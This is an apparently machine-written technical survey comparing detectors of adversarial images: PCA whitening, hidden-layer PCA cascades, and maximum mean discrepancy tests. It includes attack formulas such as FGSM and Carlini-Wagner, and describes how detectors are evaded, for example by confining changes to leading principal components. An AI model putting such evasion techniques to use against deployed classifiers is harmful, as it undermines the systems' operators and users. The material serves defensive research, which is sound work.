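# Detecting adversarial images: PCA whitening, kernel density, local intrinsic dimensionality and feature squeezing compared

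## Adversarial images, the attacks that make them and how a detector is scored

An adversarial image is a picture that someone has changed slightly so that an image classifier mislabels it, while people still see the original content. A clean image has not been altered to fool the classifier. In the best-known example, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), the classifier GoogLeNet labels a photograph of a panda correctly, but labels it a gibbon with high confidence after a faint pattern is added. The pattern changes pixels by about the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record. Random noise is far less likely to cause a wrong label, even when it changes the pixels much more.

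*Adversarial Examples* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2018) traces attacks on classifiers to 2004, when researchers fooled linear spam filters by editing the text of e-mails. Around 2014, people were surprised by how little an input had to change to fool a neural network.

A detector is a rule that scores each image and rejects it if the score passes a threshold. Between 2016 and 2019, researchers proposed a series of detectors, each based on an artefact, meaning a measurable trace that separates a set of adversarial images from clean ones. Such a trace may appear only with one attack or one dataset, so anyone judging a detector has to know how its test images were made.

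### Measuring the change

A classifier computes one score per class for an image $x$, and these scores are called logits, $Z(x)$. A softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to 1, and the class with the highest probability becomes the label. An attack changes a clean image $x$ into $x'$. In an untargeted attack, the attacker wants any wrong label, while in a targeted attack, the attacker wants one label $t$ chosen beforehand.

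"Slightly" needs a number, and the usual one is a norm of the difference between the two images, which this literature calls the distortion:

$$\|x'-x\|_p = \Big(\sum_i |x'_i - x_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

Three versions are in use. $L_0$ is the number of pixels that changed, regardless of how much. It is defined as a count because the formula is undefined at $p=0$. $L_2$ is Euclidean distance. $L_\infty$ is the largest change to any pixel.

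Two changes of similar size in one norm can differ greatly in another. In a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels with values from 0 to 1, changing ten pixels by 0.3 each gives an $L_0$ of 10, an $L_2$ of 0.95 and an $L_\infty$ of 0.3. Changing all 784 pixels by 0.03 gives a similar $L_2$ of 0.84, but the $L_\infty$ is a tenth as large and the $L_0$ is 78 times as large. None of the three norms tracks human perception exactly, so a claim that an attack is "small" means little without the norm and the pixel scale.

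### From classifying to rejecting

The obvious defence is a classifier that classifies adversarial images correctly. Goodfellow and colleagues tried this with adversarial training, which mixes newly generated adversarial images into the training data. It cut the error rate on images from their own one-step attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. But that attack is weak, and the retrained network was still 81.4% confident on average when it made a mistake.

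Defensive distillation trains a network on the output probabilities of an earlier network of the same shape, using a softened softmax. It looked better at first because it cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) modified a standard attack by rescaling the input to the softmax and making two other small changes. They got the distilled network to assign a wrong label of their choice to 96.4% of images of handwritten digits, changing 4.7% of the pixels on average.

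Distillation had made the logits roughly eighty times larger, so the probabilities were almost exactly 0 or 1 and the gradients that most attacks follow rounded to zero in 32-bit arithmetic. The attacks therefore stalled, even though adversarial images still existed.

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, knew of no defence that classified adversarial images correctly, and they say this difficulty led researchers to try rejecting such images instead. Rejection seems easier because it doesn't require recovering the right label. It is also useful in its own right. *Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) gives the examples of an autonomous drone that returns to base when it meets a suspicious input and an online service that notices a client's failed attempts and blocks the client before one succeeds.

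### The attacks, from weakest to strongest

The ranking is rough, because the attacks minimise different norms.

**Fast gradient sign method (FGSM).** Goodfellow and colleagues compute the gradient of the training loss $J$ with respect to the pixels and move every pixel by the same amount $\epsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss:

$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x,y))$$

Their explanation starts with a linear model. If an image has $n$ pixels and the weights have average size $m$, changing each pixel by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the output by $\epsilon m n$. The shift grows with the number of pixels while the $L_\infty$ distortion stays at $\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.25$ on handwritten digits, a simple softmax classifier mislabelled 99.9% of the resulting images.

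The method takes one pass of backpropagation and is not designed to find the smallest change. It is also poor at producing a chosen wrong label. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, searched over $\epsilon$ for each digit and reached a randomly chosen wrong label only 42% of the time.

**Basic iterative method (BIM).** Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, repeat the same step with a small step size $\alpha$, and after each step clip the pixels so that none strays more than $\epsilon$ from the original:

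$$x'_{k+1} = \mathrm{clip}_{x,\epsilon}\big(x'_k + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x'_k,y))\big)$$

On 50,000 photographs, the one-step attack halved the classifier's accuracy even at the smallest $\epsilon$. Increasing $\epsilon$ made the attack only slightly more effective until $\epsilon$ was large enough to make the pictures unrecognizable to people too. The iterative attack made finer changes and fooled the classifier more often.

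How easily a detector can catch the attack depends a lot on when the loop stops. Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017) built two versions in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*. BIM-A stops as soon as the label flips, so the image sits just across the decision boundary. BIM-B runs for a fixed number of steps and goes well past the boundary. On small colour photographs, both reduced the classifier's accuracy to 0.57%, but the average $L_2$ distortion was 0.48 for BIM-A and 2.14 for BIM-B. A detector that looks for images near a boundary has a good chance of catching BIM-A images but may miss BIM-B images entirely.

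**Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA).** JSMA keeps $L_0$ low by changing only a few pixels. It computes how changing each pixel would affect the scores of the target class and all the other classes. It then picks the pair of pixels that best raises the target's score while lowering the others, changes both by a large fixed amount, and repeats until the label flips or it reaches a limit on changed pixels. Searching over pairs takes a lot of computation. Carlini and Wagner estimated about $2^{36}$ operations per step for images of 299 by 299 pixels, and did not run the attack at that size.

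**Carlini-Wagner attack.** Here the attacker treats the whole task as one optimisation problem and uses gradient descent to solve

$$\text{minimise}\quad \|x'-x\|_2^2 + c\cdot \ell(x')$$

$$\ell(x') = \max\big(\max_{i\neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\big)$$

The distance term keeps the image close to the original. The loss $\ell$ falls as the score of the target class $t$ rises relative to the highest score among the other classes. The constant $c$ sets the balance between the two terms, and the attack uses binary search to look for the smallest $c$ that still yields the wrong label. A change of variables, $x' = \tfrac{1}{2}(\tanh(w)+1)$, keeps every pixel between 0 and 1 without clipping.

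Carlini and Wagner used logits because they found that the gradient of a loss built on probabilities was about $2^{-20}$ near a clean image and about $2^{-1}$ at the nearest adversarial one, so no single $c$ worked for the whole descent. With logits, the attack reached its target on every image they tried, at an average $L_2$ distortion of 1.76 on digits and 0.33 on small colour photographs. Their $L_0$ version changed an average of 16 pixels per digit, while the saliency-map attack needed 45 or more.

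The setting $\kappa$ controls confidence. Suppose the target class has a logit of 7 and its best rival 5. With $\kappa = 0$, the loss is already at its floor of zero, so a larger lead can't reduce it, and the distance term pulls the image back towards the boundary. With $\kappa = 10$, the loss is −2 and keeps falling until the lead reaches 10. This produces a high-confidence adversarial image, which is well past the boundary but more distorted.

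Such images transfer better, meaning that they also fool models other than the one they were made for. Between two ordinary digit classifiers the transfer rate climbed steadily with $\kappa$ and came close to 100% at about 20; against a distilled network it took 40. (Since $\kappa$ is in units of logits, and logits vary in size from network to network, the same value can be a large push on one model and a small one on another.)

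Testing a detector only at $\kappa = 0$ can therefore overstate how well it works. *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces* (Lu, Chen and Yu, 2018) re-tests local intrinsic dimensionality, a well-regarded detection score, on adversarial images of varying confidence and on images made to fool a different network, and reports limits in both settings.

Attack names vary between papers. Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, call the Carlini-Wagner attack "Opt", short for "optimisation-based". The attack has $L_0$, $L_2$ and $L_\infty$ versions, and papers do not all use the same one. Feinman and colleagues use "C&W" to mean the $L_0$ version, whereas Carlini and Wagner test detectors with $L_2$.

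A detector's score can depend heavily on the attack used to test it. Carlini and Wagner rebuilt a detector that applies a second network to a classifier's inner layers, and tested it on images that were not made to evade it. It caught 99% of images from the fast gradient sign and saliency-map attacks. On images from their own attack, the best version they could train caught 81% while also rejecting 28% of clean images. They say the detector was hard to train, so a more patient defender might have done somewhat better.

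### What the attacker knows

That last test used a static attack, one built against the classifier alone. Carlini and Wagner (2017) distinguish three attackers by what they know.

The zero-knowledge attacker has the classifier and is unaware of the detector. The limited-knowledge attacker knows the type of detector and how the defender trained it, but has neither its parameters nor the exact training data. This attacker trains a substitute detector on separate data of similar size and quality, attacks it, and relies on the resulting images transferring to the real detector. The perfect-knowledge attacker, also called white-box, has every parameter of the classifier and the detector.

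Adversarial images need more distortion when the attacker makes them on a substitute network and transfers them to the target. In one test on unprotected digit classifiers, an attacker with direct access to the network needed an average $L_2$ distortion of 2.05, while an attacker using a substitute succeeded 98% of the time at a distortion of 5.1.

An attacker who knows about the detector can mount an adaptive attack, which minimises distortion plus two penalties. One applies when the classifier doesn't assign the wrong label, and the other when the detector's score is on the rejecting side of the threshold. The attacker can then use gradient descent to search for an image that fools both the classifier and the detector, provided the second penalty has usable gradients.

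Of the three cases, the static attack is the natural one to test first, because a detector that misses it has already failed and there is little point in testing further. The limited-knowledge test comes last, because it is informative only when the detector stops the static attack but fails against the fully informed one.

### Error rates and AUC

The true positive rate is the share of adversarial images the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of clean images it flags. Both rates depend on the threshold.

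Suppose a detector gives four adversarial images the scores 9, 8, 6 and 3, and five clean images the scores 7, 4, 2, 2 and 1. If it rejects every image that scores above 5, it catches three of the four adversarial images and wrongly rejects one of the five clean ones, so its true positive rate is 75% and its false positive rate is 20%. Lowering the threshold to 2.5 changes these rates to 100% and 40%, while raising it to 7.5 changes them to 50% and 0%.

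The ROC curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate for every possible threshold, and the AUC is the area under that curve. The AUC equals the probability that a random adversarial image scores higher than a random clean one, so random guessing gives 50%. In the example there are 4 × 5 = 20 pairs, and the adversarial image scores higher in 5 + 5 + 4 + 3 = 17 of them, so the AUC is 85%.

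Despite its AUC of 85%, this detector misses half the attacks when its threshold is set to reject no clean images. The acceptable threshold depends on how rare attacks are among incoming images.

The same detector can get a different AUC depending on which images count as negatives and which as positives. Feinman and colleagues and Ma and colleagues include noisy images among the negatives, with random changes about as large as the attack's, because they reason that a detector should not flag harmless noise. Other papers use only clean images as negatives. Attacks also sometimes fail, so it is worth checking whether a paper counts the failures as positives. When Feinman and colleagues made fast gradient sign images from small colour photographs, the classifier still gave the right label to 7.03% of them.

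### The datasets and the detectors

Nearly all the evidence comes from four collections of images:

- MNIST: 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, 28 by 28 pixels.
- CIFAR-10: 60,000 colour images of ten kinds of object, such as trucks and airplanes, 32 by 32 pixels.
- SVHN: colour photographs of house-number digits, cropped from street-level imagery.
- ImageNet: a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and the closest of the four to practical use.

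Carlini and Wagner (2017) caution against evaluating on MNIST alone, because its security properties seem to differ from those of CIFAR-10. Several of the detectors below look much more effective on MNIST than on any other dataset.

| Detector | What it measures | Where | Artefact expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA whitening | Variance along directions that clean images hardly use | Pixels | Too much variance there |
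| Maximum mean discrepancy | Distance between a batch of images and a clean batch | Pixels, whole batch | The batches follow different distributions |
| Kernel density | Closeness to training images of the predicted class | Last hidden layer | Low density |
| Dropout uncertainty | Spread of predictions while random hidden units are off | Output, over repeated runs | Wide spread |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Growth in the number of neighbours with distance | Several layers | High local dimension |
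| Feature squeezing | Gap between predictions before and after simplifying the image | Output probabilities | Large gap |
| Mahalanobis distance | Distance to the nearest class mean, scaled by the features' covariance | Hidden layers | Far from every class |
| Log-odds under noise | Shift in the differences between logits after adding noise | Logits | Shift away from the predicted class |

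## PCA whitening: measuring variance in the rarely used directions of the pixels

The first detector in the table scores an image from its raw pixels, without running the classifier. It uses principal component analysis (PCA), a standard way to find the directions in which data varies most. An image with $n$ pixel values is a point in $n$-dimensional space, so a direction in that space is a pattern of brightening and darkening across the image. PCA finds $n$ perpendicular directions, called principal components, and ranks them by how much the training images vary along each. In photographs, the first few components account for most of the variance because neighbouring pixels usually have similar values. Patterns in which one pixel brightens while its neighbour darkens rank near the end.

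Suppose a picture has only two pixels, each with variance 0.0625, and their correlation is 0.99. The variance is 0.124 along the direction in which both brighten together, but only 0.000625 along the direction in which one brightens while the other darkens. Brightening both pixels by 0.05 moves the picture a fifth of a standard deviation along the first direction. Brightening one by 0.05 and darkening the other by 0.05 is an equally large distortion in every Lp norm, but it moves the picture 2.8 standard deviations along the second.

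### Computing the score

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images*, built a detector on this difference. It has four steps:

1. Compute the mean $\mu$ of the training images, subtract it from each, and compute the covariance matrix $C$ of the centred images.
2. Decompose it as $C = U\Lambda U^\top$. The columns $u_i$ of $U$ are the principal components, and the diagonal entries $\lambda_i$ of $\Lambda$ are the variances along them, from largest to smallest.
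3. Whiten the image under test, which means dividing each of its coefficients by the standard deviation in that direction: $z_i = u_i^\top(x-\mu)/\sqrt{\lambda_i}$.
4. Take the variance of the last entries of $z$ as the score, and reject the image if it is too high.

Whitening divides the change along each direction by the standard deviation there, so a change of 0.01 becomes 10 along a direction of variance 0.000001 (standard deviation 0.001) but stays at 0.01 along a direction of variance 1.

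The last step computes the variance across the entries of a single image, so the detector can test images one at a time. Hendrycks and Gimpel start at the 700th of 784 entries on MNIST, the 2,500th of 3,072 on CIFAR-10, and the 10,000th of 12,288 on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 64-by-64-pixel images.

### Why an attack might disturb these directions

*Enhancing Robustness of Machine Learning Systems via Data Transformations* (Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues, 2017) uses a linear classifier, which scores an image by a weighted sum $w^\top x$, to explain why adversarial changes may fall on low-variance principal components. For two components to influence the score equally, their weights must be proportional to $1/\sqrt{\lambda_i}$, where $\lambda_i$ is the variance of component $i$, so a component that barely varies needs a large weight. The smallest change that fools a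 linear classifier points along $w$, so it falls mostly on the components with large weights. When Bhagoji and colleagues trained a linear support vector machine (SVM) on MNIST, many of the low-variance components did get large weights. But the first component, which has the highest variance, had the largest weight of all because it lines up with the difference between the class averages.

*Attack-Agnostic Adversarial Detection* (2022) also builds its features from the least significant components, and justifies this choice without reference to the classifier. If the attacker's change is independent of the image, it raises the variance along component $i$ from $\lambda_i$ to at most $\lambda_i + E(\Delta p_i^2)$, where $\Delta p_i$ is the change in that coefficient. A given change therefore stands out more when $\lambda_i$ is smaller.

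The assumption of independence is the weak point, because attackers compute the change from the image. An attacker who knows about the detector can set $\Delta p_i$ to zero wherever $\lambda_i$ is small.

### The original results

Hendrycks and Gimpel tested the fast gradient sign method with a step of 10/255 and an iterative attack with steps of 1/255. Each attack targeted a randomly chosen wrong label, and they kept an image only if the classifier gave that label a probability above 50%.

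| Dataset | Entries in the score | AUC, fast gradient sign | AUC, iterative |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 700th to 784th | 100% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2,500th to 3,072nd | 100% | 92.8% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 10,000th to 12,288th | 100% | 92.4% |

All the fast gradient sign images scored more than ten standard deviations from the average for clean images. On MNIST the gap was more than ten billion standard deviations, which is strange for any measurement and a reason to be suspicious of the dataset.

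They also tried to evade their own detector. Writing $v$ for an image's score and $m$ and $s$ for the mean and standard deviation of the scores of clean images, they added two penalties to the iterative attack's loss:

$$-\log(m + s - v)\;-\;\log(v - m + s)$$

Both grow without limit as $v$ approaches the edge of the band from $m-s$ to $m+s$, which is meant to keep the search inside the band. Under this constraint, the search produced no adversarial MNIST digits and failed on 92% of the CIFAR-10 images. Hendrycks and Gimpel did not run the test on Tiny-ImageNet. They concluded that giving an adversarial image a typical score appears difficult. They also acknowledged that future attacks might bypass the detector completely, and recommended combining several detectors.

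A failed search is weak evidence that no adversarial image exists inside the band. The penalties are undefined outside the band, and a single ordinary gradient step can land far outside it when whitening magnifies pixel changes as much as it does on MNIST. Even on CIFAR-10, the search succeeded for 8% of the images, and an attacker who can choose among images may need only one.

### The border of the digits

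Carlini and Wagner repeated the analysis with their own, stronger attack. They averaged the absolute value of each component's coefficient separately over clean and adversarial images. On MNIST the averages differed greatly in the last components but not in the first, so the detector does catch static attacks there.

Adversarial MNIST images stand out in the last principal components because of the blank margin around the digits. The makers of MNIST centred each digit on a larger grid, so the pixels near the border are zero in almost every image. The last components consist mainly of these border pixels, and the final 74 together account for less than $10^{-30}$ of the variance in the training set. A typical attack makes some border pixels slightly positive, and whitening greatly magnifies these changes because it divides by the very small standard deviation of each of these components.

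Those components supply 74 of the 85 entries in Hendrycks and Gimpel's MNIST score. Whitening turns a change of one grey level, 1/255, along one of them into a number above a hundred billion, which probably explains the gap of ten billion standard deviations. Pixels that are zero in every training image produce directions with no variance, so any implementation has to add a small constant to the $\lambda_i$ to avoid dividing by zero. The size of the MNIST scores will depend largely on that constant. A rule that rejects any digit with grey on its border would probably work about as well as the detector on MNIST.

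On CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference between clean and adversarial images. They concluded that the detector is specific to MNIST.

It also fails on MNIST once the attacker knows about it. One way to evade it is to leave the border pixels alone. A more general way is to restrict the attack to the first $k$ components:

$$x' = x + \sum_{i\le k} a_i u_i$$

An attacker who changes an image only along the first $k$ principal components leaves the later coefficients unchanged, because the components are at right angles. If the detector computes its score from only those later coefficients, the score is also unchanged, so any threshold that accepts the clean image accepts the adversarial one. On MNIST, the attacker can still use 699 of the 784 directions. Carlini and Wagner confirmed that attacks restricted to leading components produce adversarial images that the detector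 misses.

### Why the CIFAR-10 results disagree

An AUC of 92.8% or 100% is hard to reconcile with "no detectable difference". Most of the gap probably comes from how much the attacks changed the images. A fast gradient sign step of 10/255 on all 3,072 pixel values has an $L_2$ distortion of about 2.2. In a separate experiment with the same step size, Hendrycks and Gimpel's iterative images had an average distortion of 0.43. The Carlini-Wagner attack needed an average of only 0.17 on the CIFAR-10 network used in the re-test.

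The score is a variance, so the attack's contribution to it grows with the square of the change. If all three attacks spread their changes over the components in the same way, the fast gradient sign images would have about 165 times as much excess variance as the Carlini-Wagner images, and the iterative images more than six times as much. This comparison is rough because the networks differed and different attacks may favour different components, but it fits the original results, in which the attack with the larger changes was easier to detect.

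The rule for keeping images has the same effect. At $\kappa=0$ the Carlini-Wagner attack stops at the decision boundary, where the target class has a probability of about one half or less, so Hendrycks and Gimpel would have discarded many of the images that Carlini and Wagner tested. The images they kept were further past the boundary and probably more distorted.

The two papers also measured different things. Carlini and Wagner compared the average coefficient of each component and gave no AUC for the original score on CIFAR-10. A difference too faint to see in any single component might still show up in a variance over 573 of them.

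They also say that on CIFAR-10 even weak attacks often succeed against defences that work on raw pixels. This doesn't fit the explanation by size, but they give no figures for this detector. Computing the whitened variance on Carlini-Wagner images of CIFAR-10 at increasing values of $\kappa$ would settle the matter, but neither paper reports it. Until someone does this, the original AUCs are best read as results for comparatively large changes.

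### Taking the directions away from the classifier

Restricting an attack to the leading components defeats the detector, but if adversarial images really depend on the last components, it should also require far more distortion. Bhagoji and colleagues proposed a defence that can test this. They train the classifier on the first $k$ PCA coefficients of each image and discard the rest, so changes in the later directions don't affect the label.

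With 40 components kept on MNIST, a Carlini-Wagner attack with full knowledge of the defence needed 1.7 times as much distortion as without the defence to make a small fully connected network mislabel 60% of the digits. Accuracy on clean images fell by 0.8 percentage points. For a linear SVM with 80 components, the factor was about 6, which would be expected if the large-weights explanation holds best for linear classifiers.

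They also tried a softer version, which they call anti-whitening. It multiplies each coefficient by $\lambda_i^{c/2}$, which shrinks the low-variance directions without removing them. Whitening is the same formula with $c=-1$. With $c=2$ and an $L_2$ distortion of 1.0, anti-whitening cut the success of a one-step gradient attack from 41% to 17%. Keeping 40 components worked equally well against the attack but reduced accuracy more.

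Carlini and Wagner rebuilt the defence with 26 values of $k$, the number of components kept, from 9 to 784. The network with 25 components was the hardest to attack, and fooling it took nearly three times as much distortion as fooling the same network with all 784. So the low-variance directions matter to this kind of network. But nearly any ordinary convolutional network with no defence was more robust than the defended one and more accurate, at 99.5%.

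The comparison changes two things at once, because a network trained on PCA coefficients loses the image's layout and so can't use convolutions. Carlini and Wagner therefore ran a second test. They projected each image onto its leading components, converted the result back into an image and trained a convolutional network on those images. This network reached 99% accuracy with 25 or more components, but it was no more robust than a convolutional network trained on the original images.

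That result is strong evidence against the idea behind the detector. If adversarial images depended on the rare directions, removing those directions from the network's input should have made it harder to fool. Bhagoji and colleagues also found only a marginal gain on a convolutional network, and suggest that PCA removes local detail that the convolutions use.

### PCA on hidden layers

Li and Li (2016), in *Adversarial Examples Detection in Deep Networks with Convolutional Filter Statistics*, looked for the same trace inside the classifier. They applied PCA to a late layer of VGG, an ImageNet classifier, using 50,000 clean images and 4,000 adversarial ones made with L-BFGS, an early optimisation attack. The first two components did not separate the two groups. In components far down the ranking, clean images followed a bell curve, while some adversarial images lay five or ten standard deviations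 from the mean.

A detector built on these last components separated the two groups with more than 99% accuracy, but Li and Li abandoned it. They reasoned that the last components contribute almost nothing to the classification, so an attacker who knows of the defence can make them look normal and still get the wrong label. Carlini and Wagner later confirmed this objection for pixels. *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020) found a similar split in hidden features: a classifier reached 94.1% accuracy on the first 9 components and 20.5% on the 10th to 512th. Adversarial images nevertheless stood out on the 10th to 512th, which helps the Mahalanobis detector described later.

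Li and Li's final detector treats the output of each convolutional layer as a collection of samples, one for each position in the image. For every layer, it records the average size of the whitened PCA coefficients, the extremes and three percentiles. An SVM at the first layer accepts the images it classifies as clean with high confidence and passes the rest to an SVM at the next layer, and so on. The cascade labels an image adversarial only if no stage accepts it, so its true and false positive rates are the products of the rates at each stage. With nine stages that each detect 98% of adversarial images, the cascade detects 83%.

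On L-BFGS images, the cascade was right 90.7% of the time for VGG-16 and 83.4% for AlexNet, an older and shallower network. Carlini and Wagner say the first stage caught 80% of adversarial images with no false positives, but Li and Li report that it made a final decision on more than 80% of clean images, with 100% precision.

The re-test used the Carlini-Wagner attack to both train and test the detector. On MNIST, the first stage caught 62% of adversarial images but also rejected 37% of clean ones; on CIFAR-10, it caught 56% and rejected 40%. The full cascade rejected 92% of clean images on MNIST and 98% on CIFAR-10.

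Those last two figures should be read with some caution, because Carlini and Wagner describe a cascade that rejects an image if any stage does, whereas Li and Li's rejects it only if every stage does. Under Li and Li's rule, each added stage lowers both the false positive rate and the true positive rate. Two independent stages, each with a true positive rate of 62% and a false positive rate of 37%, would together catch 38% of the attacks and reject 14% of clean images. The first-stage figures don't depend on the rule, and they are poor enough to make the detector ineffective on these two datasets. Carlini and Wagner did not repeat the test on ImageNet, where Li and Li had run theirs.

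Li and Li also argued that their features would block attacks that follow gradients. Testing this was unnecessary in the re-test because a static attack had already evaded the detector. The argument looks doubtful because a maximum or a percentile has a gradient almost everywhere.

### Later PCA detectors

Later work mostly kept PCA and dropped the whitened variance. In *Principal Component Properties of Adversarial Samples*, Jere, Herbig and colleagues (2020) apply PCA to a single image, treating its rows as the data, so they need no training set and can handle ImageNet photographs. A 224-by-224-pixel image gives 224 components. They remove the components one at a time, starting with the least important, and run the classifier on each reconstruction until the label changes. The detector's two features are the number of components at that point and the probability of the label. Feature squeezing,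 covered below, uses a similar idea.

Across three networks and three attacks, including Carlini-Wagner, a detector trained on one combination of attack and network was right 93.36% of the time on average when tested on others. The clean images were 128 that the classifier had labelled correctly, so the figure doesn't show how often the detector would reject a clean image that the classifier finds hard. (Jere and colleagues cite Carlini and Wagner's re-test as showing that PCA is an effective defence on small datasets such as MNIST, which is a generous reading of it.)

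In *Efficient detection of adversarial images*, Yadav, Mundra and colleagues (2020) add random numbers to the last 1,000 PCA coefficients of a CIFAR-10 image, which correspond to low-variance directions. They turn the result back into an image and flag the original if the label changes in any of up to 25 attempts. Noise in these directions hardly alters a picture, so if it changes the label, the original image was probably close to a decision boundary.

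This detector flagged all the Carlini-Wagner images and 1.9% of clean ones. It caught only about 75% of the images from the fast gradient sign method and from projected gradient descent, a close relative of the basic iterative method. Carlini-Wagner makes the smallest changes of the three attacks, but it is the easiest for this detector to catch because it stops right at the decision boundary. Hendrycks and Gimpel's detector was strongest on the fast gradient sign method, which makes large changes.

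Neither team tested an attacker who knew about the detector. The obvious way to try to evade Yadav and colleagues' detector is to make a high-confidence image, far enough past the decision boundary that the noise no longer flips its label. This might work, given the detector's lower detection rates on the other two attacks. An attacker could try to evade Jere and colleagues' detector by making an image that the classifier mislabels both in full and when reconstructed.

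*Adversarially Robust One-class Novelty Detection* (2021) reports good results in white-box tests, but for a different task. A novelty detector learns one class and flags everything else, so it can lose more detail than a classifier can and still work. The paper describes dimensionality reduction as a counterintuitive way to protect a classifier.

*A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (2026) uses PCA as only one step in a larger detector. The detector takes its features from CLIP, a model trained on images paired with text, and condenses them with PCA. PCA did this better than a minimum, maximum or mean on a validation set of clean images and images from various attacks on a classifier.

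## Testing a batch of images at once: maximum mean discrepancy

A PCA detector has to find traces of an attack in a single image. *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples* (Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues, 2017) presents an easier task, in which the defender has a batch of clean images and must decide whether a second batch is all clean or all adversarial. This is easier because a trace too faint to detect in one image may still show up in an average over fifty.

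They expected such a trace because a classifier works well on images that follow the same distribution as its training data. It mislabels adversarial images, so those must follow a different distribution. But this argument doesn't establish how large the difference is, and a small one could take more images to detect than a defender will ever have.

### Measuring the distance between two batches

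Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) starts from a kernel, a function that gives the similarity of two images. Grosse and colleagues use the Gaussian kernel on raw pixels:

$$k(a,b) = \exp\left(-\|a-b\|_2^2/\sigma^2\right)$$

It equals 1 for identical images and falls towards 0 as they move apart, and the bandwidth $\sigma$ sets how fast it falls. Let $x$ and $x'$ be two random clean images, and $y$ and $y'$ two random images from the source of the incoming batch. Then

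$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = E[k(x,x')] + E[k(y,y')] - 2E[k(x,y)]$$

The first two terms are the average similarity within each group, and the last is twice the average similarity across them. If both groups follow the same distribution, these cancel and the MMD is zero. With a Gaussian kernel the reverse also holds, so the MMD is zero only if the distributions are identical. (The name comes from an equivalent definition, in which MMD is the largest gap between the two groups' averages that any function from a certain family can produce.)

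The measured discrepancy between two finite batches is almost never exactly zero, even if both are clean. The defender therefore uses a permutation test to estimate how large a value chance alone would produce.

Suppose each image is a single pixel. The clean batch has grey levels 1, 2 and 3, the incoming batch has 5, 6 and 7, and $\sigma = 1$. The average similarity is 0.501 within each batch, counting each image's similarity to itself, and 0.002 between the batches, so the squared MMD is 0.501 + 0.501 − 2 × 0.002 = 0.998.

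If all six images came from one distribution, it wouldn't matter which batch each image was in. So the test pools the images and splits them into two batches of three in all 20 possible ways. Splitting them into 1, 2, 5 and 3, 6, 7 gives a squared MMD of 0.65. Only the original split and the same split with the batches swapped reach the observed value of 0.998. The p-value is the share of splits that give at least the observed value, which here is 2 in 20, or 10%.

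The usual rule is to reject the incoming batch if the p-value is 5% or less. This batch passes, as any batch of three would, even though its grey levels don't overlap with the clean ones. With four images on each side there are 70 deals, and the smallest possible p-value drops to 2.9%.

Realistic batches have too many possible deals to try them all, so the test draws $R$ at random. If $b$ of these give at least the observed value, the p-value is $(1+b)/(R+1)$. The rule then rejects at most 5% of clean batches, however many deals it draws. Its power is the share of adversarial batches it rejects.

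### Fifty digits, or a hundred

Grosse and colleagues looked for the smallest batch size at which the test rejected in all 200 repetitions. Two of the attacks on MNIST target simpler classifiers. One moves an image across the boundary of a linear SVM, and the other changes the few pixels that a decision tree uses.

| Attack on MNIST | Change to each digit | Smallest batch |
|---|---|---|
| SVM attack | step of 0.25 | 10 |
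| Fast gradient sign | step of 0.275 on every pixel | 50 |
| Saliency map | 16 pixels on average | 100 |
| Decision-tree attack | 1 pixel on average | none, even at 500 |

Batches of 10 to 50 were enough on two datasets that don't contain images, one of Android apps and one of blood samples from cancer patients and healthy people. The test accepted about 95% of clean batches, as it should.

The attacks that change a digit most are the easiest to detect, but harmless changes also raise the MMD. Between sets of 1,000 digits, the MMD was 0.105 for clean test images and 0.281 for fast gradient sign images with a step of 0.07. It was higher for digits that Grosse and colleagues had only mirrored (0.306) or blurred (1.021).

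They also ran the test separately on each class, which cut the batch needed to detect the saliency-map attack from 100 images to 50. According to their table, this worked only when they grouped the digits by original class, though in the text they attribute the improvement to grouping by the class the model assigned. The difference matters because a defender sees only the assigned class.

### The 2017 re-test

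Carlini and Wagner confirmed that the test accepts clean batches, then gave it images from their own attack. It failed to reject a batch of 100 adversarial digits, and on CIFAR-10 it failed even with 10,000 images. They called MMD one of the most powerful tests of its kind and concluded that statistical tests would need significant changes to detect adversarial images.

The result on digits fits the table above. A fast gradient sign step of 0.275 produces an $L_2$ distortion of up to 7.7, while the Carlini-Wagner attack needs a distortion of about 2 on an unprotected network.

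The CIFAR-10 result is harder to interpret. Ten thousand images are the whole CIFAR-10 test set, and Carlini and Wagner don't say which clean images they compared them with. If they used the same 10,000 images before the attack, every adversarial image had a nearly identical image in the other batch. The observed MMD would then be smaller than the MMD from almost any reshuffling of the two batches, and the test could hardly have rejected the null hypothesis. Still, later work reproduced the failure on CIFAR-10 with six attacks.

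### A better kernel

That later work, *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2020), argues that the fault lay in how people had used MMD, not in MMD itself.

Their main complaint is about the kernel. Two photographs of different trucks differ in their pixels far more than a photograph differs from its adversarial copy, so a Gaussian kernel on pixels mostly registers what the pictures show. Gao and colleagues multiply it by a term that compares what the classifier makes of the images:

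$$k(a,b) = \big[(1-\beta)\,s(a,b) + \beta\big]\,q(a,b)$$

Here $q$ is a Gaussian kernel on pixels, and $s$ is a Gaussian kernel on the features in a layer just before the classifier's output, where adversarial images look quite different from clean ones. The constant $\beta$, between 0 and 1, ensures that the MMD is still zero only when the two distributions are identical.

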